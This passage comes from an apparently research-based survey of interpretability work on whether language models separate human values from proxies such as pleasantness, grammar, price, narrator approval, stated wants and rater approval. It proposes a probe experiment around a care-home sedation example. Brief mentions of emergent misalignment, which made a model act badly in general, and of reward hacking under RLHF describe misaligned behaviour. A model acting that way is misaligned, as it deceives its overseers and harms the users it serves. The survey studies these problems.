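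*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an early attempt to read wellbeing from a model, had a related weakness. It used pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions. In one pair, a new toothbrush either has soft bristles or hurts the owner's gums. The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. Labels were needed only to decide which end of the direction meant "better". In one OpenAI model, this single direction identified the better scenario in 73.7% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-large, an older model trained on the benchmark's labels, got 74.6%.

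Freire and colleagues concluded that language models develop implicit representations of human utility. But the labels record how pleasant a typical American would find each scenario, and four of the seven prompts they tried used the word "pleasant" or "pleasantness", so the result shows that the model represents simple pleasantness. That may satisfy someone who thinks wellbeing consists entirely of pleasure, but it doesn't meet the working definition of human values, because a drowsy evening under a warm blanket could score well no matter how much the resident wanted to see a daughter.

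### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

People easily distinguish moral goodness from good grammar or a high price. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models do too. The researchers used 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each, with between zero and four or more grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. A second set of 68 kept the grammar correct but included one of four background objects, from cheap to expensive. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse might wear a $25 Casio or a much more expensive watch.

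Both sets are crossed examples, since the moral quality of the action is unrelated to the grammar or the price. An average of 41 people rated each sentence in the first set for morality or grammar, and the morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.05. The correlation between morality and actual prices in the second set was also 0.05.

Many models mixed up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. In Qwen2.5 7B, morality ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with grammar ratings and 0.73 with ratings of economic value. On a scale from −10 to +10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22.

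The table shows how strongly six models' ratings correlated with morality and with what the models were supposed to be rating.

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
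| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last three are closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. Recent closed models kept grammar separate from morality, and the larger ones also kept price separate. Learning from text therefore doesn't inevitably cause the confusion. But it affects several of the open models that interpretability researchers usually study, so a test on those models could make two concepts seem harder to separate than they are in the best systems.

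The confusion mostly ran one way. Moral content changed Qwen2.5 7B's judgements of grammar and price, but bad grammar and expensive watches did not change its moral judgements. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and almost not at all with grammar. This is encouraging, since a measure of moral goodness taken from a model may be fairly safe from contamination by grammar and price. But these are easy cases, because people wouldn't expect either to be confused with morality.

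Some of the confusion came from how the models understood the question. Cho and colleagues tried a prompt that defined each term. For example, it told the models to judge what an object would cost to buy, regardless of moral or emotional associations. The correlation between morality and price then remained significant in only five of the 19 models that had shown it. Asking models to reason before answering removed the significant correlation with grammar in all 11 models that had shown one, but giving them a few example ratings made that correlation stronger in ten of the 11. A model that can separate two kinds of good when asked carefully must have the information to do so, even if it blends them when it answers quickly.

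#### Inside the models

Cho and colleagues also looked for the confusion in the activations of open models. They built a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 bad actions from the average for 48 good ones, and built directions for grammar and economic value the same way. The moral direction predicted people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, but not unrelated properties such as animals' size.

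They then measured how far the 68 sentences lay along each direction. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the morality and grammar readings had a correlation of 0.75. Here too, the moral reading depended only on morality, while the grammar reading depended on both. The economic direction was less stable, and its readings had a correlation with the moral readings of 0.37 at an early layer but −0.80 at a middle one. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model associates morality with high economic value or with low economic value, depending on the layer.

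To test whether the moral direction affected the models' answers, the team replaced the activation *x* with *x − 2(d·x)d* while the models rated the sentences, where *d* is the moral direction scaled to length one. Ordinary ablation subtracts *(d·x)d* once, which removes that part of the activation. Subtracting it twice reverses it. The team used the reversal because ordinary ablation did not reliably disrupt moral ratings.

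The reversal made the grammar ratings of Qwen2.5 7B more accurate when applied in the middle layers. It also raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Two other models gave similar results, and ratings of unrelated properties did not change. This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the grammar and economic judgements.

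The improvement suggests that the model also stores moral information outside direction *d*, which Cho and colleagues mention as a possible reason why ordinary ablation failed. It does not show that the team removed the moral information. Suppose a grammar rating equals *g + (a + b)m*, where *g* is how grammatical the sentence is, *m* is how moral the action is, *a* is the influence of morality through *d*, and *b* is its influence by other routes. Ordinary ablation leaves *g + bm*, while the reversal leaves *g + (b − a)m*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the reversal cancels the interference completely and ordinary ablation only halves it. If *b* is zero, the reversal gives *g − am*, which is just as inaccurate as the original rating.

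#### Separating morality from sentiment

Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and cruelties unpleasant, so sentiment could explain all of these results. Cho and colleagues tested this with 17 scenarios that had no moral content, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They added the same grammatical errors and background objects as before.

Sentiment explained little of the confusion about grammar. Pleasantness and grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 across 11 models, compared with 0.37 for morality and grammar ratings, and the correlation with pleasantness was significant in only one model. But pleasantness correlated significantly with economic ratings in eight of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B that correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality, so sentiment alone could account for much of that model's confusion about price.

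A further test included sentences that came close to cheerful accounts of wrongdoing. The team paired pleasant events with bad actions and unpleasant events with good ones. In one sentence, a stallholder sells out by noon and keeps the extra money when an old man overpays. In the other, the stallholder has a miserable morning but runs after the old man to return the money. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two sentences equally pleasant but the second much more moral.

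In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings still had a correlation of 0.38 with grammar ratings on these sentences, or 0.30 after adjusting for pleasantness. Their correlation with economic ratings was 0.45 before the adjustment and 0.46 after. Sentiment therefore does not fully explain the effect of moral content in this model, which counts against the view that a sentiment reading is all researchers need. The new sentences only partly separated morality from pleasantness, since the two still had correlations of 0.57 and 0.67 in the two new sets. No people rated the sentences. The test also measured how morality affects other ratings, not whether a pleasant setting makes the model less likely to notice a wrong.

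### The same machinery for different norms

Prudence and good manners are much closer to morality than grammar and price are. If a model prefers "Comforting a crying child" to "Mocking a crying child", the component responsible could be responding to morality, to any judgement of conduct, or to a word such as "morally" in the prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to tell these explanations apart in 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

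They wrote pairs of short phrases in which a small change makes one version better than the other. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing what each was for, and the researchers kept 227 on which the annotators largely agreed:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking the child.
- 107 pairs about other norms, covering prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and the quality of evidence. In one, somebody either greets or avoids the host of a party.
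- 40 descriptive pairs about how good a thing or situation is, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought.

Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is". The researchers scored each phrase as the probability a model assigned to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability it assigned to 14 negative ones.

#### Attention heads

An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Liga and colleagues used activation patching on one head at a time, copying its output from the better version of a pair into a run on the worse version and recording how far the verdict moved. If *e* is that change, the head's share of the effect on the pair is

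*share of head h = |e*ₕ*| / (sum of |e| over all heads)*

Using shares matters because nearly every head had a larger raw effect on the moral pairs than on the original comparison pairs. Comparing raw effects would have made most of the model look specific to morality.

The researchers had already used a separate set of pairs to pick ten heads per model that seemed to respond to moral content. On those pairs, the ten heads' share for moral phrases was 1.3 to 2.1 times their share for neutral ones in 13 of the 14 models. With only neutral comparisons, the researchers could have concluded that they had found a moral circuit.

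In the comparison with other norms, however, the heads that seemed to handle morality did just as much for prudence and good manners. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share for moral pairs divided by their share for other norms was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

These heads also contribute to both kinds of judgement. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. The heads also mattered on text from another source. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

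The heads may respond even when no norm is involved. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share for these pairs as for the other norms. Language models checked the added pairs instead of the annotators, so the evidence is a little weaker. If the result holds up, the heads respond both to what is good for a person and to whether that person behaves well, even though something like winning a raffle can matter to the winner without having moral merit. A reading based on these heads could therefore confuse a resident's interests with the manners of the staff.

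A direction can have the same problem. The researchers built one from the average difference in activation between the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs. Adding it made all 14 models judge moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favourably. The direction built the same way from moral pairs was similar, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94. A values direction built only by contrasting good cases with bad ones will probably contain a lot of this general approval.

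The moral direction in *Value Entanglement* came from good and bad deeds with no comparison to other norms, so it too may partly be a direction for good conduct in general. But it can't simply be a direction for every sort of goodness, because reversing it improved the grammar ratings instead of ruining them.

#### Features that follow a word

The SAE features were less informative than the heads. Liga and colleagues studied 14 SAE dictionaries from seven of the models and selected the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word at the end of the prompt. When a descriptive phrase, such as one about the harvest, ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When a moral phrase lost the word "morally", their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its original level.

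An earlier check in one model supports the same point. The features' average activity was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.007 when the same prompts ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" replaced the original ending. Someone who named these features after the prompts that activated them would have called them moral concepts. The SAEs also captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair, so the models may have moral features that these SAEs missed.

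Evaluative words can mislead a search for a model's concept of human values. If every "valued" example ends with a phrase such as "which was good for them", a feature for that phrase could look like a feature for values. Running the same examples without the phrase would reveal the mistake.

#### Which kind of good

The models did have information about which norm applied. Each prompt gave five examples and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Every model's top choice among the five norms matched the annotators' choice on 81% to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% for random guessing.

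The researchers also looked for this information in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using prompts that did not ask for it. They used a Jacobian lens, which approximates a model's remaining layers with a linear map to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. This gave them a direction for moral words that did not depend on the test pairs. Removing that direction, or swapping it for another norm's direction, weakened verdicts on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts on other pairs weakened less or not at all.

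The effect is small, but it matters for whether near-miss concepts can be separated. The models use mostly the same mechanisms for all these judgements, but a separate signal encodes the kind of judgement and slightly affects the result. A probe could therefore distinguish moral good from other kinds of good.

Topic could explain some of this, since moral phrases mention theft and cruelty more often than etiquette phrases do. To control for topic, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins" that differ in who would suffer. For example, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one version and their own in the other. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The scene and nearly all the words are the same in both versions, so the classifier was using something closer to the moral standard itself. Editing a story so that a harm falls on a different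 person would also be a useful test for a values probe.

The conclusions about heads apply mainly to verdicts in words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models had to choose between options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing every random set of ten in only six or seven of the 14 models. Human values matter for alignment mostly through their effect on what a system chooses to do, so the heads that produce moral vocabulary may not be the most important ones to study.

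### Familiar wording

A text can also resemble descriptions of good behaviour without describing any. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, or sometimes one letter, in 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies to give them a very different meaning. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". They then had 374 people and four models rate the scenarios. Each person saw either the original or the reworded versions.

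On a scale from −4 to +4, people rated the first version of the beard scenario −2.94 and the second 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. The same happened with apparent good deeds. People gave 2.60 to a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to one for *rightfully* convicted prisoners, while the model gave 3.86 and 3.81.

Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at 0.54. The same correlation was 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-3.5, 0.80 for Llama-3.1 70B and 0.83 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. All four models' ratings had correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wording, so testing only the original scenarios would not have revealed the problem.

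Schröder and colleagues tested only four models, which are now old, so their results don't support the broad conclusion that language models generalise by similarity of text and not by meaning. Some of the rewordings also look like typos, and a model may have corrected "shave" to "shame", although the instructions said that strange wording was deliberate. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against that conclusion. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number in prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the directions' readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Familiar wording alone would not explain this change.

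The rewording method is still useful for testing probes. It changes what is at stake for people but keeps nearly all the words the same, so a probe that relies on typical good-deed vocabulary should fail. Labelers also don't need to know any hidden facts.

### A narrator who approves of harm

No published experiment appears to have varied a narrator's approval independently of the harm to the people described and then measured the effect in a model's activations. The closest evidence comes from models' answers.

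van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They made small changes to the posts and asked four models who was at fault. In one change, the narrator adds a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here." If the models simply adopted the narrator's opinion, they would blame the narrator less. Instead, verdicts that the narrator alone was at fault became 1.9 percentage points more common.

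In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When his closing question was changed to a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-defence as a sign that a narrator is not credible.

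So models do not always copy a narrator's approval, but they do react to it. A values probe could make the opposite mistake and treat a narrator's pride as a sign of harm. In the care home example, it might correctly classify the sedation as harmful because the nurse boasted about it, then wrongly do the same for a nurse who was proud of keeping everyone awake for visitors.

Retelling the posts in a neutral first- or third-person voice had a larger effect, changing 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for changes to irrelevant details. The retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary, so point of view may not fully explain the effect. Even on unaltered posts, asking for an explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, which shows how unstable these judgements are.

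Two other studies point to more general effects of framing. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can change models' moral answers, sometimes in a harmful direction. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), reading negative stories made some models more tolerant of mildly unethical behaviour and others more likely to condemn harmless behaviour. First-person stories had the larger effect in several models. Neither result shows whether the models still represented the harm when their answers changed.

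Reading the activations could help to settle that, using four versions of one story. The residents would be either sedated or awake for their visits, and the narrator would end with either "and I was glad of it" or "and I was ashamed of it". Suppose a candidate values direction gave these readings:

| | Narrator glad | Narrator ashamed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents awake | +3 | +1 |
| Residents sedated | +1 | −1 |

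Sedation lowers the reading by 2 however the narrator feels, and the narrator's shame also lowers it by 2. The direction gives equal weight to how the residents spend their evening and the narrator's opinion of it, so it gives the same reading to a glad narrator's account of sedation and an ashamed narrator's account of a family visit. A direction for human values should give different readings for sedation and a family visit, and nearly the same reading whether the narrator is glad or ashamed.

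The story would have to state plainly what the residents wanted and what happened to them. Otherwise the narrator's opinion would be evidence about the facts. A nurse who is ashamed of an evening probably knows something bad about it, and a good values probe should respond to that evidence.

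## What people value and what people say they value

A resident's own words are usually better evidence of the resident's values than what a nurse takes pride in or a brochure praises, so stated values are an especially close proxy for human values. The two can still differ for at least five reasons, which these invented cases illustrate.

| Why they differ | What the resident says | What the resident values |
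|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | "I'd rather sleep", to punish a son who missed last week's visit | Being awake when the son comes |
| Social pressure | "Quiet evenings suit me", in front of an exhausted nurse | Staying up for visitors |
| Ignorance of facts | "Yes, please", to a sedative that the resident takes for a vitamin | Being awake, which the tablet prevents |
| Poor self-knowledge | "Visits only tire me", from someone who is cheerful for days after each one | The visits |
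| Change of mind | "I like an early night", on last year's form | Staying up, now that there is a grandchild to see |

The five cases require a model to do different things. An insincere or pressured resident knows what they want, and the model has to infer it from more than their words. The resident who asks for the vitamin is sincere, and the request conflicts only with what they would want if they were informed. Last year's form was accurate when the resident filled it in, so the model mainly has to keep track of dates. Poor self-knowledge is the hardest case to label, because the resident would sincerely reject the label.

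*CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning, includes stories in which a character denies a desire and the model has to explain why. Researchers could reuse these stories to test probes. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo predicted people's individual preferences with only about 57% accuracy from their self-introductions and stated preferences about language models, which suggests that people's descriptions of themselves can reveal little about what they prefer. The descriptions may have been wrong, or they may have left out whatever the preferences depended on.

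### Why choices do not settle the question

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences come from choices that involve constraints and trade-offs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the two often differ in people and that language models show a similar gap.

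Choices are imperfect evidence of what people value, because they also depend on what people believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) defines a belief as a part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. Many combinations of belief and desire can therefore produce the same action.

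Suppose a resident values a vitamin at +1 and sleeping through a visit at −10, and is 95% sure that the tablet is a vitamin. The expected value of taking it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45, so the resident takes it. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that the resident doesn't mind sedation. But if the resident had the same values and were only 90% sure, the expected value would be −0.1 and the resident would refuse.

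People also make mistakes. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

*P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))*

where *u* is how much the person values each option and *β* is how reliably they choose the better one. If a resident chooses visits over television 73% of the time, *β(u_A − u_B)* is about 1. The resident could value visits far more but choose carelessly (a difference of 10 and a *β* of 0.1), or value them slightly more and choose carefully (0.5 and 2). The choices alone cannot distinguish these.

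*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences and decision errors together and predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning. Its subjects were language-model agents playing games, so its results are not evidence about people, though its method could be used to study them. Revealed preference is best treated as another near-miss proxy, which fails in different cases from stated values. A probe trained on both could make use of the cases where they disagree, but researchers would still have to decide which one to trust in each case.

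### What models represent about other people's wants

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the one needed here. In each message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages come in pairs that end with identical words, so only the earlier text shows which the sender wants. Kwon tested linear probes on six open models, using phrasings absent from the probes' training data. In all six models, the probes always identified what the sender wanted, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

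Kwon then removed the stated preference, leaving only context. A present for the sender's mother implies a wish for recognition, and a piece for a portfolio implies a wish for criticism. Probes identified the implied want with 87% to 95% accuracy, although counting words now gave 65%. The messages about presents also sounded warmer, so Kwon varied warmth and want independently. A probe trained on warm messages scored 83% on neutral ones in one model but 63% in another, so some of the signal probably depended on the context.

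A probe trained only on stated wants also correctly classified a small set of handwritten messages that stated no preference, such as one from somebody who was six months sober and wanted to tell someone. The models therefore seem to represent stated and inferred wants in a similar way. This could make the two hard to separate when they conflict, which they never did in Kwon's messages. It would be easy to write new messages in which they do, such as one where someone asks for blunt criticism of a birthday present while plainly hoping for praise.

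Three of the six models often represented what a person wanted but did not act on it. They withheld unrequested feedback from only 57% to 65% of the people who wanted recognition, and steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. In two of these models, however, when people had explicitly asked for criticism, the same steering reduced the share of replies containing feedback from about 80% to about 10%. Steering had made the models treat these people as if they wanted recognition. Improved behaviour after steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction tracks what a particular person wants.

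Hidden feelings raise a similar problem to denied wants. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of the hidden cases and 71% of the openly expressed ones, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when somebody stays calm when they would normally be angry. A similar signal for a resident who is pretending to be fine would be useful, if it worked outside the training data.

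Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for units in language models that respond to stories about other people's minds. One of their test sets compares both stories about desires and stories about false beliefs with control stories. It can therefore locate units that respond to mental states in general, but not units that distinguish wanting from believing.

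### Speaking as someone who was wrong

Most experiments that separate words from an underlying state concern facts, because researchers can check facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that speaks as a historical character, such as Charles Darwin, comes to represent the character's mistakes as true. For each of 15 characters, they collected 120 falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

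Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then gave models the characters in several ways. Some models received only a prompt or a list of biographical questions and answers. Others received role-play fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's worldview and also trains the model on its own self-descriptions in character.

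For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last two columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
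|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play fine-tuning made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but hardly changed which statements it represented as true. When challenged, it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. Prompting alone had similar results. Mistaken beliefs from the character's era scored slightly higher on the truth readings than other falsehoods, but still fell on the false side of the scale.

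The three truth readings are not strictly comparable. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the same model's readings for ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01. The paper describes the 0.12 for character training as a rise relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected. The behavioural tests still give good support for the contrast between playing a part and a deeper change, as does a comparison in which character training had less effect than misalignment training with the same amount of data.

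The most useful result here comes from a second probe, which separated falsehoods that an era believed from falsehoods it would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe's direction, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. All the statements in this test were false, so the second probe could not succeed by detecting truth. The truth probe gave both kinds similarly low scores. But real historical mistakes probably sound more plausible than other falsehoods, so the second probe may have detected plausibility instead of what the era believed.

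These results show that a model can voice an opinion, and represent who would hold it, without representing it as correct. By analogy, a model could represent that residents ask for quiet evenings without representing that they value them. The analogy is loose because Sturgeon and colleagues studied what a model says in character, whereas here the model reads about a resident's request.

### One store for what is believed and what is so

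*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reported that linear probes could read both a story character's belief and the view of a reader who knows everything. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where a model separates belief from reality. In a typical prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is actually red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is.

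Steele and colleagues used a form of activation patching that copies only a small part of an activation, chosen by searching for a part that changes the answer when copied. At the word that names the colour, they found a part that controls which colour the model attributes to Anna. In three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the same part had 87% to 95% as much control over the colour the model gave for the real cup. They call it a "value slot", where "value" means the stored colour, not something people care about.

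The model's activations separated belief from reality at the end of the question. The researchers copied in a different part of the activation at that point, taken from an unrelated story about another object in another colour. In every test, the model switched between Anna's colour and the real colour, and it never gave the colour from the other story. The copied part therefore determined which colour the model retrieved, but did not supply the colour itself. The parts for belief and reality were nearly perpendicular, and removing the belief part from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero.

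If statements and values work the same way, a single direction could fail to separate them. Let *s* be +1 if a resident says they want to sleep early and −1 if they say they want to stay up, and let *v* record in the same way what they actually value. Let *q* be 1 when the question is about the resident's words and 0 when it is about their values. The model retrieves

*a = q·s + (1 − q)·v*

A probe trained on questions about values would learn to read *a*, and would pass every crossed example that ended with such a question. On a question about the resident's words, the same direction would follow the words. With equal numbers of both questions and all four combinations of *s* and *v*, it would match the resident's values only 75% of the time. The researchers would have found a direction for whichever answer the model currently needs. (An unlabelled search for truth can similarly find the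 opinion of a character called Alice, as a later section describes.)

This failure can be avoided. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a separate probe at the colour word could tell with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality. The activation at that word contained the distinction, but not in the part that controlled the answer. To find what a resident values, researchers may need one reading for the item and another for whether the resident said it or values it.

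Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. In the base models, a part of the activation that controlled one kind had 74% to 97% as much control over the other. This fits Kwon's finding that a probe for stated wants also detects inferred ones. In a further test on GPT-4o-mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and the character then saw someone paint it another colour. The model updated the belief 91% of the time, but when the text repeated the original belief after the painting, the model went back to it every time. Repeating a resident's request for quiet might similarly outweigh good evidence that the resident wants something else.

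*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, extended the work to nine contexts, including beliefs, dreams, paintings and reported speech. Probes that distinguished one context from reality scored 0.89 to 0.92 on closely related contexts and 0.53 to 0.76 on others. Belief and reported speech formed one of the related groups, so "Anna believes" and "Anna said" may affect the activations in similar ways. This suggests that it may be hard to separate what people say from what is on their minds. However, Anna's beliefs never contradicted her own words in the stories, and none of the nine contexts was about wanting.

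The companion paper also showed that the information a model reports can differ from the information it reasons from. Qwen2.5-3B was given a rule that assigned objects to Anna or Ben by colour. Changing one part of its activations always changed the colour it reported but never changed who it assigned the object to. In a second model, the same kind of change altered the assignment about half the time. An experiment on values should therefore test a model's advice as well as its answers about what a resident wants.

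### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study of a model's activations on text where a person's words conflict with what the person wants. Researchers could run one using the care home example. For each of the five reasons in the opening table, they would write stories with all four combinations of what a resident says and what the resident values. In the stories about insincerity, one resident would claim out of spite to prefer sleep, and another would claim out of spite to prefer visits. In the matching stories, the residents would mean what they say.

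In half the stories, a reliable narrator would state the value, and in the other half, behaviour would show it, such as a resident's relief when the sedatives stop. Every story would include a second resident who wants the opposite, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the general mood. The order of the evidence and the number of times the resident repeats the request would vary. The stories would also need several wordings, because the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift with prompt changes that should not matter.

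Each story would then end with one of two questions: which box will the resident tick on the home's form, or will the resident, knowing all the facts, be glad to have slept through the evening? Researchers would train a probe on *v* using four of the five reasons and both questions, then test it on the fifth, so that the probe could not rely on signs of spite or embarrassment.

| Reading on the test stories | Most likely explanation |
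|---|---|
| Follows what the resident values under both questions | The model has a separate direction for what the resident values |
| Follows the words under the form question and the value under the other | Both use a common store, and the question selects between them |
| Follows the words under both questions | The probe has found stated values |
| Follows the value except when the resident mistakes the sedative for a vitamin | The probe has found present desire, not informed preference |
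| Is near zero whenever words and value differ | The direction mixes the two about equally |
| Follows whichever evidence came last or most often | The probe is tracking recency or repetition |

Interventions would further separate the first two explanations. If the model has a separate values direction, changing it should change the model's advice to the nurse and its prediction of whether the resident will be glad, but not its prediction about the form. If there is a common store, changing the stored item should change both predictions. Copying activity from the end of a form question in another story should make the model give this resident's stated wish, even when the other resident's wish was different. Given the results on belief, a common store is the most likely outcome, at least in models of similar size.

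### Values may have no answer key

All the experiments on facts rely on an answer that does not depend on what anyone in the story says, such as the cup being red whatever Anna thinks. Sturgeon and colleagues could label belief in the aether a mistake because physicists have since rejected it. If researchers repeated that study with a Victorian's values, such as a belief that children should stay silent at meals, they would have to decide whether those values were mistaken. They could use modern opinion as the label, but that is also a set of stated values, so the study would compare what people in two eras said they valued.

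Some of the test sentences for emergent misalignment already have this problem. They cover theft, violence and betrayal as well as history, and the instructions for writing them defined the "true" sentence in each pair as the one that was factually correct or morally good. A high truth reading for a moral sentence might therefore only mean that most people endorse it.

Researchers need labeled examples more than once, because training can move the direction they are measuring. The truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, and the average similarity before and after Open Character Training was 0.40. Sturgeon and colleagues could fit new probes to the same true and false statements. Researchers with a values probe would have to reuse their original labels, and any mistake in those labels would carry over to the new probe.

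In the proposed experiment, the stories' writers set the correct answers. A probe that passed would show that a model can distinguish a fictional resident's values from what the resident says when the text supplies enough evidence. It would not show that the model is right about real residents, whose values researchers can only infer from words, choices and feelings.

Saying that you value something sometimes also helps create the value. A resident who has never cared much about visits might tell a daughter, "From now on I'm staying up for you", and come to care about the evenings partly because of that promise. The value may not exist yet when the resident says this.

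## What people value and what raters approve

Rater approval differs from the other near-miss proxies because developers deliberately train models to earn it. They collect grades for a model's answers and adjust the model until its grades improve. By contrast, a model may absorb the tone of brochures from ordinary text without anyone intending it to. If a finished assistant represents any of the proxies strongly, approval is probably one of them.

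### How approval enters a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and developers usually train it so that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

*P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))*

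This is the formula for noisy choice from the previous section, with rewards in place of what the person values. Finally, developers train the main model to write answers that score well. In the standard version, the model maximises the average of *r − βD*, where *D* measures how far it has drifted from the model it started as and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this version.

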